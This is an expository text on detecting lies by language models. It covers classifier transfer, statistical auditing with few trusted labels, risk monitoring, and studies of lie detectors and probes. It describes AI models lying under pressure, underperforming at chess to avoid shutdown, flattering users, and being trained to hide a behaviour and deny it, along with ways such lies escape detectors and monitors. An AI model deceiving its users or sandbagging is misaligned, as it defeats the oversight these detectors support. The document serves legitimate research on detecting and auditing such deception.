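Some classifiers are meant to work where their labeller can't. In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate a person's posture from radio waves, which pass through walls and reflect off the body. People can't label radio reflections by looking at them, so the labels came from a camera.

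Zhao and colleagues attached a web camera to the radio sensor and recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus. OpenPose, an existing vision program, located points on the body in each camera image. The radio network learned to reproduce OpenPose's locations for 14 of these points, such as the head, elbows and knees, from 3.3 seconds of radio reflections at a time. Every training scene was visible to the camera, because OpenPose can only label people who appear in the image.

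To test the network on people behind walls, the researchers needed trusted labels. They built a system of eight cameras that could see the hidden people and annotated 1,000 examples by hand, which they used only for testing. The scores are average precision, which measures how well the predicted points match a person's real posture, with a maximum of 100.

| | Visible people | Visible people, loose match | Visible people, strict match | People behind a wall |
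|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio network | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| OpenPose (the labeller) | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 | fails |

The training data included no examples with a wall between the sensor and a person, so importance weighting couldn't have helped. The network still worked because a wall weakens the reflections but preserves their structure, and the network's design lets it recognise the same pattern anywhere in the space. It can therefore recognise a person behind a wall much as it recognises one in front of it. The relation between the input and the target stayed the same even though the labeller no longer worked.

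The radio network also avoided some of OpenPose's labelling mistakes. OpenPose sometimes detected a person in a poster or a mirror, which explains much of its lower score for loose matches. Radio reflections don't show the picture on a poster, so the network couldn't learn when OpenPose would make this mistake. The network did less well in other situations, such as when people were behind metal cabinets or standing close together.

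A developer who trains a lie detector on models whose beliefs can be checked, then uses it on a model whose beliefs can't be, also assumes that the relation between input and target stays the same. Physics gives a reason to expect this for radio waves, and the test with the eight cameras confirmed it, but no comparable law makes two language models lie in similar words.

### Language-model classifiers on new tasks

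Evidence about the outputs of language models is mixed. Dubanowska and colleagues tested hallucination detectors that read a model's internals, including simple probes and two published methods, ReDeEP and SAPLMA. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth, a dataset with the three tasks described above, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. ReDeEP's settings also failed to transfer. On a third dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned on that dataset, but 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

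The differences in base rate between tasks help explain why the detectors had looked better. On RAGTruth as a whole, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 for a Llama-2 model, depending on the version. A rule that labels all data-to-text answers, and only those, as hallucinations scored 0.71. Within each task, where this shortcut doesn't help, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. The data-to-text prompts had a distinctive format, and a simple probe could identify them perfectly from the model's activations.

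Martin and Roger found much better transfer with classifiers that read text. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation with a single word or digit. One training set had 50,000 artificial conversations, labeled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The test set contained records of AI agents at work, and the question was whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Training on the cyberattack conversations gave 75% of the improvement from training on other agent records.

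Less closely related training data mostly helped less. However, training on film reviews was surprisingly helpful on a test for hidden reasoning, partly because the original model's scores on that test were badly calibrated. Adding cyberattack conversations to a small set of agent records improved results even at a ratio of 14 to 1. Rewording the question or changing the form of the answer made no difference.

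But training also made the models worse at following a new question. After training on cyberattacks alone, a model flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation even when the question was only about cyberattacks. When Martin and Roger asked whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" for the kinds of harmful conversation it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

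These results are compatible with those of Dubanowska and colleagues, because the two kinds of classifier started from very different points. The hallucination detectors had learned little that could transfer, since even the best logistic regression probes had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.69 when trained and tested on a single RAGTruth task. "Hallucination" may also cover errors too different for one detector to recognise, and the same could be true of different kinds of lie. The Qwen3 models, by contrast, could already follow a written question before they were trained as classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also expect language models to handle unfamiliar inputs better than probes do, because language models are more general.

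Neither study used labels from a signal that was unavailable to the classifier, so neither tested whether errors in proxy labels transfer along with the skill. They might, because the model asked about French users kept answering "yes", applying what it had learned from the labels even when the question called for something else. A classifier trained to label role-play as lying could likewise keep making that error in a new domain.

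## Checking the classifier with few trusted labels

A classifier can become less accurate when the data change, and trusted labels for the new data are expensive. A developer can estimate the classifier's accuracy without those labels, using the new inputs and the classifier's scores, but only by assuming something about what has changed.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the only useful cue in a conversation is a certain excuse, and a classifier flags every conversation that contains it. In the training data, half of the conversations contain a lie, and the excuse appears in 90% of those and in 30% of the honest ones. The classifier therefore flags 60% of the conversations. After a few months of use, it flags only 36%. There are at least two possible explanations:

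- The model makes the excuse less often, but a conversation with the excuse is as likely to contain a lie as before, and so is a conversation without it.
- Lies have become rarer, but the excuse is still in 90% of the conversations with a lie and 30% of the honest ones.

| | Training data | Excuse is rarer | Lies are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Conversations with a lie | 50% | 35% | 10% |
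| Flags that are correct | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

The new inputs are identical in the last two columns, so analyzing them cannot show whether three quarters of the flags are correct or only one quarter. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that, unless something is known about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the developer's assumptions allow just one relation between input and target. Any method that estimates accuracy correctly when only the inputs have shifted will be wrong when only the base rate has shifted. If the relation can change freely, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

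Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate that needs no new labels. The developer takes labelled cases that come from the same source as the training data but are new to the classifier, and finds the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new data. On a range of image and text datasets, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But the confidence scores are the same in both of the worlds above, so the estimate is also the same and must be wrong in at least one of them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relation between input and label has not changed. Estimating accuracy from the agreement between several label sources instead requires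 assuming that their errors are unrelated.

### Correcting the average with an audit

An audit, meaning a small random sample of trusted labels, removes the need for these assumptions. Prediction-powered inference combines the audit with the classifier's output on all the other cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists with many machine predictions and few measurements. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey statistics.

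Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 conversations contain a lie. The classifier flags 22% of them. A reviewer then studies a separate random sample of 400 from the same source and finds 16 false flags and 8 missed lies. In the audit, the classifier therefore flagged 8 conversations too many, or 2% of 400. Subtracting this from 22% gives an estimate of 20%. With f for the classifier's verdict (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise), y for the trusted label, N for the number of unaudited cases and n for the size of the audit,

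estimate = average of f over the N cases − average of (f − y) over the n audited cases,

standard error = √[variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N].

The difference f − y is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 24/400 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and the variance of f is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716. The standard error is √(0.0596/400 + 0.1716/10,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The audit alone, in which 80 of the 400 conversations contained a lie, would also give an estimate of 20%, but with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2.0 points. Matching 1.3 points without the classifier would take about 960 trusted labels.

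| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count the flags | 22% | 21.2% to 22.8% |
| Audit only | 20% | 16.1% to 23.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 17.5% to 22.5% |

Counting the flags gives the narrowest interval but ignores the classifier's bias, which can be large even when its accuracy is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that the rate estimated by a classifier with accuracy r can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, depending on whether its errors are all false flags or all misses. The classifier in the example is 94% accurate, so its count could be up to 6 points too high for one version of a model and 6 points too low for another. Without an audit, the developer could be sure which version lies more only if the true rates differed by more than 12 points. In one experiment, they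 graded ten leading models against answers from Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of a standard set of exam questions right. The resulting ranking was very different from the real one.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the classifier's quality. A useless classifier widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. However, the audited cases must be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest, and the classifier must not have been trained on them.

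### When the classifier doesn't help

Now suppose the audit of 400 finds 20 correct flags, 20 false flags and 20 misses. The classifier is still right in 90% of cases, and 10% of conversations contain a lie. The variance of f − y is 40/400 = 0.10, slightly more than the variance of y, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The standard error is 1.6 points with the classifier and 1.5 points without it, so the developer would do better to ignore the classifier.

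When lies are rare, the variance of f − y is roughly the share of conversations falsely flagged plus the share missed, while the variance of y is roughly the share correctly flagged plus the share missed. The misses appear in both, so the method helps only if correct flags outnumber false ones, which is hard to achieve for a rare target. In the previous section's example, where 1% of conversations contained lies, only 15% of flags were correct, so using that classifier with this method would more than double the standard error.

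*PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that the original method can do worse than the audit alone, and adds a weight λ:

estimate = audit average of y + λ × (average of f over the N cases − audit average of f).

Setting λ = 0 gives the audit alone, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ is the covariance of f and y divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of f. For the audit with 20 cases of each kind, the best λ is 0.43 and the standard error is 1.35 points, slightly lower than with the audit alone.

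Even with the best weight, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the classifier's outputs and the true labels. With unlimited unlabelled cases, the audit is as precise as one that uses 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many trusted labels without the classifier. The classifier that flags 22% of conversations has a correlation of 0.82, so using it would be equivalent to roughly tripling the number of trusted labels. Using the classifier whose flags are correct 15% of the time would be equivalent to having only about 1.15 times as many.

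Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many cases the judge labels. In lie detection, this limit applies when the classifier makes mistakes at least as often as the model lies. For example, if the model lies in 1% of conversations, a classifier with 98% accuracy can at best halve the number of trusted labels an audit needs. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

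The weight is also a problem in small audits, because the developer has to estimate it from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from the labelled data alone holds only for large audits. For normally distributed data, the method reduces the error only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of cases in the audit. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 cases and 0.05 for 400. Labels for lies are yes-or-no, so these thresholds are only a rule of thumb, but they suggest that the problem mostly disappears in audits of several hundred cases.

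The intervals can also be too narrow when the audit is small, because choosing the weight to fit the audited cases makes the remaining error look smaller than it is. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions whose correlation with the true values was 0.81. With 20 labelled cases, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed from the labels alone. The remedy is to split the audited cases in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

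### Why rare targets are expensive

Accuracy and the share of conversations that contain a lie are averages over all conversations, so every audited conversation helps estimate them. The miss rate is the fraction of lies that the classifier fails to flag, so only audited conversations that contain a lie help estimate it.

To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of lies, a developer needs to test it on about 300 randomly chosen known lies, and it must catch every one. If it misses one, the developer needs about 470. The figure of 300 comes from the fact that a classifier with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all of n lies, which falls to 5% at n = 299. Finding 300 lies takes an audit of about 30,000 random conversations if 1 in 100 contains a lie, or about 300,000 if 1 in 1,000 does.

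The developer can't avoid this by collecting lies that the classifier has flagged, because those are by definition lies it caught. Lies that testers instruct the model to tell are easy to collect, but the classifier may catch them more easily than lies the model tells in actual use.

A rough estimate of the miss rate is cheaper than a strict bound, but the cost still depends on how rare lies are. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, study recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate. If R is the recall, ε the share of positive cases and w the desired standard error, a random audit needs about

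R(1 − R) / (w²ε)

labels. Estimating a recall of 90% to within a standard error of 3 points requires 100 lies, or 10,000 conversations if 1% contain a lie. Estimating an accuracy of 90% with the same precision takes only 100 conversations.

### Sampling by score

An audit can find more lies by focusing on conversations with high scores. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 100 lies. The 1,000 conversations that the classifier scores high contain 90 of the lies, and the 9,000 that it scores low contain the other 10. The developer can audit 400 conversations.

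| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Lies | 90 | 10 |
| Random audit: cases (expected lies) | 40 (3.6) | 360 (0.4) |
| Audit by score: cases (expected lies) | 200 (18) | 200 (0.2) |
| Weight in the audit by score | 5 | 45 |

The audit by score should find about 18 lies instead of the random audit's 4. But high-scoring conversations make up half of the audit and only a tenth of the data, so a simple average would put the share of lies at about 4.5% instead of 1%. To correct this, the developer weights each audited conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The standard error is then about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the random audit. The developer has to apply the same weights to every other result, including accuracy and recall.

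Misses among low-scoring conversations are still hard to estimate. The audit will probably find no lies in its sample of 200, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with lies in up to 1.5% of the 9,000 conversations. That would be more than 130 missed lies, compared with 90 caught. If the audit does find one lie, its weight of 45 lowers the estimated recall from 100% to 67%. Sampling by score greatly reduces the number of labels needed to check the flags, but only a large sample of unflagged conversations can show that misses are rare.

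Marchant and Rubinstein choose the sampling rates in stages. After each batch of labels, their program updates its estimate of where the positive cases are, then samples more heavily where another label would reduce the error most. It must keep sampling every type of case that affects the result because, as with importance weighting, no weight can make up for a type that is never sampled. The method was best or close to best in six of seven tests. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports a further improvement from Poisson sampling, in which a separate random draw for each case determines whether it is labeled.

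### An alarm for rising error rates

An audit describes a classifier at one time, and its error rate can rise later. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring. Their method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, use trusted labels to calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate.
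2. At each step after deployment, collect a few new cases with trusted labels and a larger number without. Have a second model label all of them.
3. Estimate the error rate from the second model's labels, and correct it with the trusted ones.
4. Average these estimates over all steps so far, and calculate a lower bound on the true average.
5. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the first step by more than a chosen tolerance.

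Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every step would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Zhang and colleagues use wider bounds that hold at all steps at once. The developer chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the guarantee holds for any kind of shift, no matter how bad the second model's labels are. In the experiments, this maximum was usually 25%, which is high for a system that people would shut down after an alarm, but a lower maximum would delay real alarms.

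The experiments used one trusted label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method, which also used labels from a second model, raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a version that used only the trusted labels. A method with no trusted labels raised no alarm. In another task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the second model's labels and step 530 without them. These labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the image task and 12% in the question task. Better labels led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the second model, compared with step 509 for the weakest of the five models tested.

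Because the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, a long period of good performance can delay detection of a sudden failure. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the method tolerates a rise of 5 points. The average doesn't reach 10% until 500 steps after the jump, and the alarm comes even later. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration and cite other methods for detecting a sudden rise.

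### New data with no trusted labels

Sometimes trusted labels exist only for earlier settings. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026), Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha measure the proxy's error in each earlier setting and assume that its error in the new setting comes from the same distribution.

For example, suppose a classifier has been audited on five models. It overestimated the share of lies by 1, 3, 4 and 3 points on four of them and underestimated it by 1 point on the other. The average bias is 2 points. The variance of these five numbers is 3.2, but some of that comes from the limited size of the audits. If sampling error accounts for 1.2, the variance of the bias itself is 2.0, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On a sixth model, the classifier flags 22% of 10,000 conversations, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The corrected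 estimate is 20%, and its 95% interval is

22 − 2 ± 1.96 × √(0.4² + 2.0),

or about 17% to 23%. Scoring more conversations from the sixth model would shrink only the 0.4, so the interval would stay almost as wide.

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues simulated settings that differed in their inputs and sometimes also in the relation between proxy and target. They applied a correction from labelled settings to a new one, as in prediction-powered inference. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate, so they contained the true value less and less often. Importance weighting fixed this when only the inputs had shifted, but not when the relation had changed too. Adding the variance of past biases improved the intervals in both cases, but was less reliable with only a few past settings, which give a poor estimate of that variance.

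They also tested the adjustment on comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments. They hid one publication's trusted labels at a time and checked whether the classifier's 95% interval overlapped the interval from those labels. The overlap rate was 64% without the adjustment and 96% with it. In controlled experiments with a predicted long-term outcome, the adjustment raised the rate from 68% to 100%. Overlap is a lenient test, because two intervals can overlap even if one of them misses the true value. The adjusted intervals were also wider than those from trusted labels, by a factor of 1.3 for the comments and 2.9 for the experiments.

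The adjustment can't correct for a change unlike any in the earlier settings. Auditing five models from one company may be little help in estimating the classifier's bias on a model from another company, or on one trained in a new way.

### What the audit has to measure

An audit's results apply only to the data it was drawn from. In the example with 10,000 conversations, false flags made up 4% of cases. Suppose a new version of the model raises this to 10%, while lies and misses stay as common as before. The classifier now flags 28% of conversations, and a developer who still subtracts the old correction of 2 points gets 26% instead of the true 20%. Leaving out audited conversations on which reviewers can't agree causes a similar problem, because the classifier probably makes more mistakes on those than on the rest.

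The audit labels must also measure the target. In the earlier role-play example, the classifier reproduced the belief check's mistakes, so it flagged 50% of conversations, including the 10% that were honest role-play. If the developer audits it with the same belief check, the two agree in every case, so the correction is zero. With 10,000 conversations, prediction-powered inference then gives a 95% interval of 49% to 51%, although the true share is 40%. A larger audit with the same check wouldn't change this, but a reviewer who recognised role-play would find the error in about 40 of the 400 audited conversations. This requires a reviewer who can determine the truth, and there may be no such reviewer if the target is what a model believes.

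## Lie detectors trained on belief-check labels

Belief-check labels, like those in the press-officer example, mark a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers. Several studies in 2026 trained or tested lie detectors on these labels or similar ones. The detectors did very well on the kinds of lie they had trained on and much worse on others. It is often unclear whether the labels were right.

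### What the label measures

Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for new collections of lies by language models, defines a lie in the usual way, as a statement the model believes to be false. The model's belief is whatever it states consistently in conversations without direct pressure to lie. Events in a conversation can also reveal a belief, as when a coding model writes that its code runs just after seeing its tests fail.

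This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI points out that the traditional definition in philosophy does, so under that definition someone who says "great weather today" in heavy rain isn't lying. The difference affects labels in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. In one example, a model wrote that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench labels this reply as deceptive, although the reader learns the truth from it.

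Labeling this way also assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. Let b₀ be the model's belief in the neutral conversation, b₁ its belief under pressure, and s its statement under pressure. By the definition, s is a lie if s ≠ b₁, but the label is "lie" if s ≠ b₀. For a yes-or-no claim, the label is therefore wrong whenever pressure has changed the belief. A model that states its new belief is sincere but gets the label "lie", while a model that states its old belief is lying but doesn't get that label. Asking the neutral question more often improves the estimate of b₀ but gives no information about b₁.

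### When a contradiction isn't a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, but they expect similar problems with labels for lies.

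A model may state a falsehood by reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without a plan, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Smith and colleagues think it probably learned to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish a reflex from a plan, an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit.

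A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one prompt from the MASK honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, which contradicts the facts in the prompt, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, all but one rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a set of real prompts. The question may have drawn the models' attention to the artificial setting, so their ratings don't prove that they noticed it while answering the MASK prompts.

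A belief check can label an answer a lie even when the model openly says it answered wrongly on purpose. An early version of one Liars' Bench dataset paired questions about dangerous biology with a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong multiple-choice answer, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Comparing that answer with the one it gave to a neutral prompt would produce the label "lie", but a model trying to deceive the user would probably not have explained what it was doing.

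Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. With the MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again. The researchers conclude that the plain statement probably changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen honest.

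A classifier can learn all of these label errors, as it did with role-play earlier, because the conversation it reads usually includes the prompt that causes them.

### Unrelated questions

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a detector that questions the suspected liar. Its premise is that a model that has just lied answers even unrelated questions slightly differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it as follows:

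1. Ask a model science questions that it answers correctly under a harmless prompt, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie.
2. After each answer, ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it.
3. For each of the 50, record the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".
4. Train a logistic regression to predict from these 50 numbers whether the first answer was a lie.

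The original detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal and showed promising results on lies unlike those in its training data. Because the method has to continue the conversation with the model, it can't be used on a stored transcript from a model that is no longer available. The first step also includes a simple belief check, since it keeps only questions the model can answer correctly.

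### Twelve ways to tempt a model

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings that can lead a model to lie. In one, a chess program faces shutdown if it plays too well. In another, a user states a wrong opinion and the model may agree. In a third, a star marks one of the answers to a question. Some models choose the starred answer even when it is wrong, and justify the choice without mentioning the star.

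At first, the team took labels directly from changes in the model's behaviour under pressure. This worked badly for sycophancy (agreeing with users against one's own belief) because models sometimes change their answers at random, and the labelling script counted these changes as sycophantic. The team then had GPT-5 review each case using the correct answer and other records, which changed about 25% of the labels. In a variant where the model judges text presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable under this review.

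The review made the labels more consistent with the researchers' reading of the transcripts, but it also changed what the labels measure. The researchers instructed GPT-5 not to infer intent and to count a statement as a lie if it conflicted with the evidence in the transcript or with the correct answer, unless the model was uncertain or had made an honest mistake. The final label therefore partly measures accuracy. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator in 53 of 65 cases, with at most 10 cases for each kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

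They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" about a transcript with a single letter. Half the examples were lies, and each detector trained on half of the kinds of lie. On those kinds, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the kinds left out of training, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the question without training. Longer training and more varied data didn't close the gap. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99.

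The score of 0.95 may be too high, because the human annotator disagreed with GPT-5 in nearly one case in five. If the labels were wrong that often and the errors were random, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82, by the earlier formula for AUROC measured on noisy labels. With errors in one case in ten, the limit would be 0.90. Either the labels are better than this small check suggests, or the detectors learned to predict some of the labeling errors.

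Qwen3-235B didn't train on the labels, so it can't have learned their mistakes. But language models share many errors, so it may have misjudged the same cases as GPT-5. Some transcripts were also easy to judge. In one setting, the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation) told the model to lie, and any judge that saw this prompt could use it as evidence.

### Why the detectors didn't transfer

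One of three possible explanations from Hopkins and colleagues is that a model can't inspect the causes of its own answers. The star may determine its choice, but when the model explains that choice, it may construct a reason from the question alone. It would then lack the information it needs to say whether it lied. Consistent with this, models were better at spotting lies when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves. However, the team suggests this difference could also arise because a third-person question lets a model step out of a role. The explanation also applies only to detectors that judge their own answers, because a separate classifier has access to the star in the transcript.

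If a model with low confidence reflexively adopts the user's view, the detector may also learn to recognize agreement instead of lying. The unstable sycophancy labels fit this explanation, but they also fit random changes of answer, which the team had already found in these settings.

The third explanation is that the prompts changed the models' beliefs, so some statements labelled as lies were sincere. This could explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, where the labels are least certain. It is less convincing for the chess setting, because a threat of shutdown gives a model no reason to believe a different move is best.

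The detectors may have learned what each setting looks like, which could explain the result even if the labels are correct. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in a task with ASCII text also worked on the chess games, where the model again hides an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised lies of this kind. In the chess example that Hopkins and colleagues published, the honest model's prompt describes a strong player and the lying model's prompt threatens shutdown, so a detector could label both correctly without looking at the moves. Training the same detector with the final answers removed would test for this confound.

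### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 labelled examples from four open models in seven datasets. According to Cadenza Labs, it sorts lies by what they are about and what led to them. A lie can be about the world, such as a false answer to a trivia question, or about the model itself, such as its abilities or past actions. The prompt can encourage the lie, or the model can have learned it in training. Cooney and colleagues report that both the unrelated-questions detector and an established type of probe had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of these settings.

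Probe performance varies widely even among lies that the prompt encourages. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, including parts of Liars' Bench and MASK. The standard probe is trained on simple factual sentences, each paired once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with one to pretend to be deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a Liars' Bench game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374, well below chance, on MASK questions about known facts.

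Probes trained on part of a dataset and scored on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the data contained enough information to do much better. With fine-tuned models, Hopkins and colleagues likewise found near-perfect detection of familiar lies and poor transfer to others. As before, a probe could reach such scores by recognising the prompts that lead to lies.

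Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build a separate probe for each kind of deception. Changing the training instruction to one about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK facts from 0.374 to 0.697. Across the ten datasets, the best targeted instruction raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. But they chose the best instruction for each dataset by its score on that dataset, which inflates the improvement. A developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect couldn't choose the instruction this way.

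### Models trained to lie

An AI model that learned to lie in training may show fewer signs that a detector can use than one following a prompt to lie. To study such lies, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a certain fault. A false statement alone doesn't show that one of these models is lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

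They therefore trained 13 new ones, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion weights each:

1. Write a system prompt that describes a hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it. One prompt has the model treat the user as a woman and deny knowing the user's gender.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt.
3. Have a stronger model make small corrections.
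4. Remove the system prompt and train the model on these transcripts.

The model then shows the behaviour without the prompt. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine verb endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no such information. On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, models based on the newer Qwen used the trained gender 78% of the time, and models based on the older Qwen used it 60% of the time. Models trained to do badly at maths on purpose mentioned this plan in their reasoning for 94% of new maths questions. These results are much better evidence of a hidden belief than a false denial alone.

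Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe, which they developed, reads activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied. The third is the detector that uses 50 unrelated questions. They trained a separate version of each detector for each model. The table gives median scores for the trained lies and for false trivia answers that the prompt encouraged.

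| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A misplaced threshold explains part of the fall, since both probes still have an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. The researchers had set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers, and few of the trained lies can have reached the Apollo probe's threshold. The Apollo probe's developers had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure was 73%.

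The trained lies also differ from the trivia lies in that they are about the model itself. To separate the effect of subject from that of training, the team gave the system prompt about the user's gender to models without the special training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its worse performance on the trained models probably comes from the training.

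Prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, each detector's balanced accuracy rose with a general index of model capability (rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71). Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for trained lies, because their model organisms were all about the same size.

### The judge that reads the reasoning

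A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, performed much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each transcript with the model's written reasoning but without the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model was lying on a scale from 0 to 10. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly due to their method of verifying beliefs, which removed every answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

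Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals the hidden belief in 60 of them. The filter removes the other 40. A judge that catches 54 of the remaining 60 appears to detect 90% of lies, but if it can't detect a lie without such reasoning, it would catch only 54 of the original 100. Training also made such reasoning more likely, because the models learned from transcripts in which the reasoning stated the belief. A model that came to lie in some other way might not write down its belief.

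The score is only partly circular, because the judge still had to tell these lies apart from honest answers to similar questions. The score shows that a judge can use reasoning that reveals a lie, but not how often reasoning reveals one. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem for any label taken from written reasoning. Deception that the model never writes down is labeled "honest", so the test can't distinguish a detector that responds to deception from one that responds only to talk about it.

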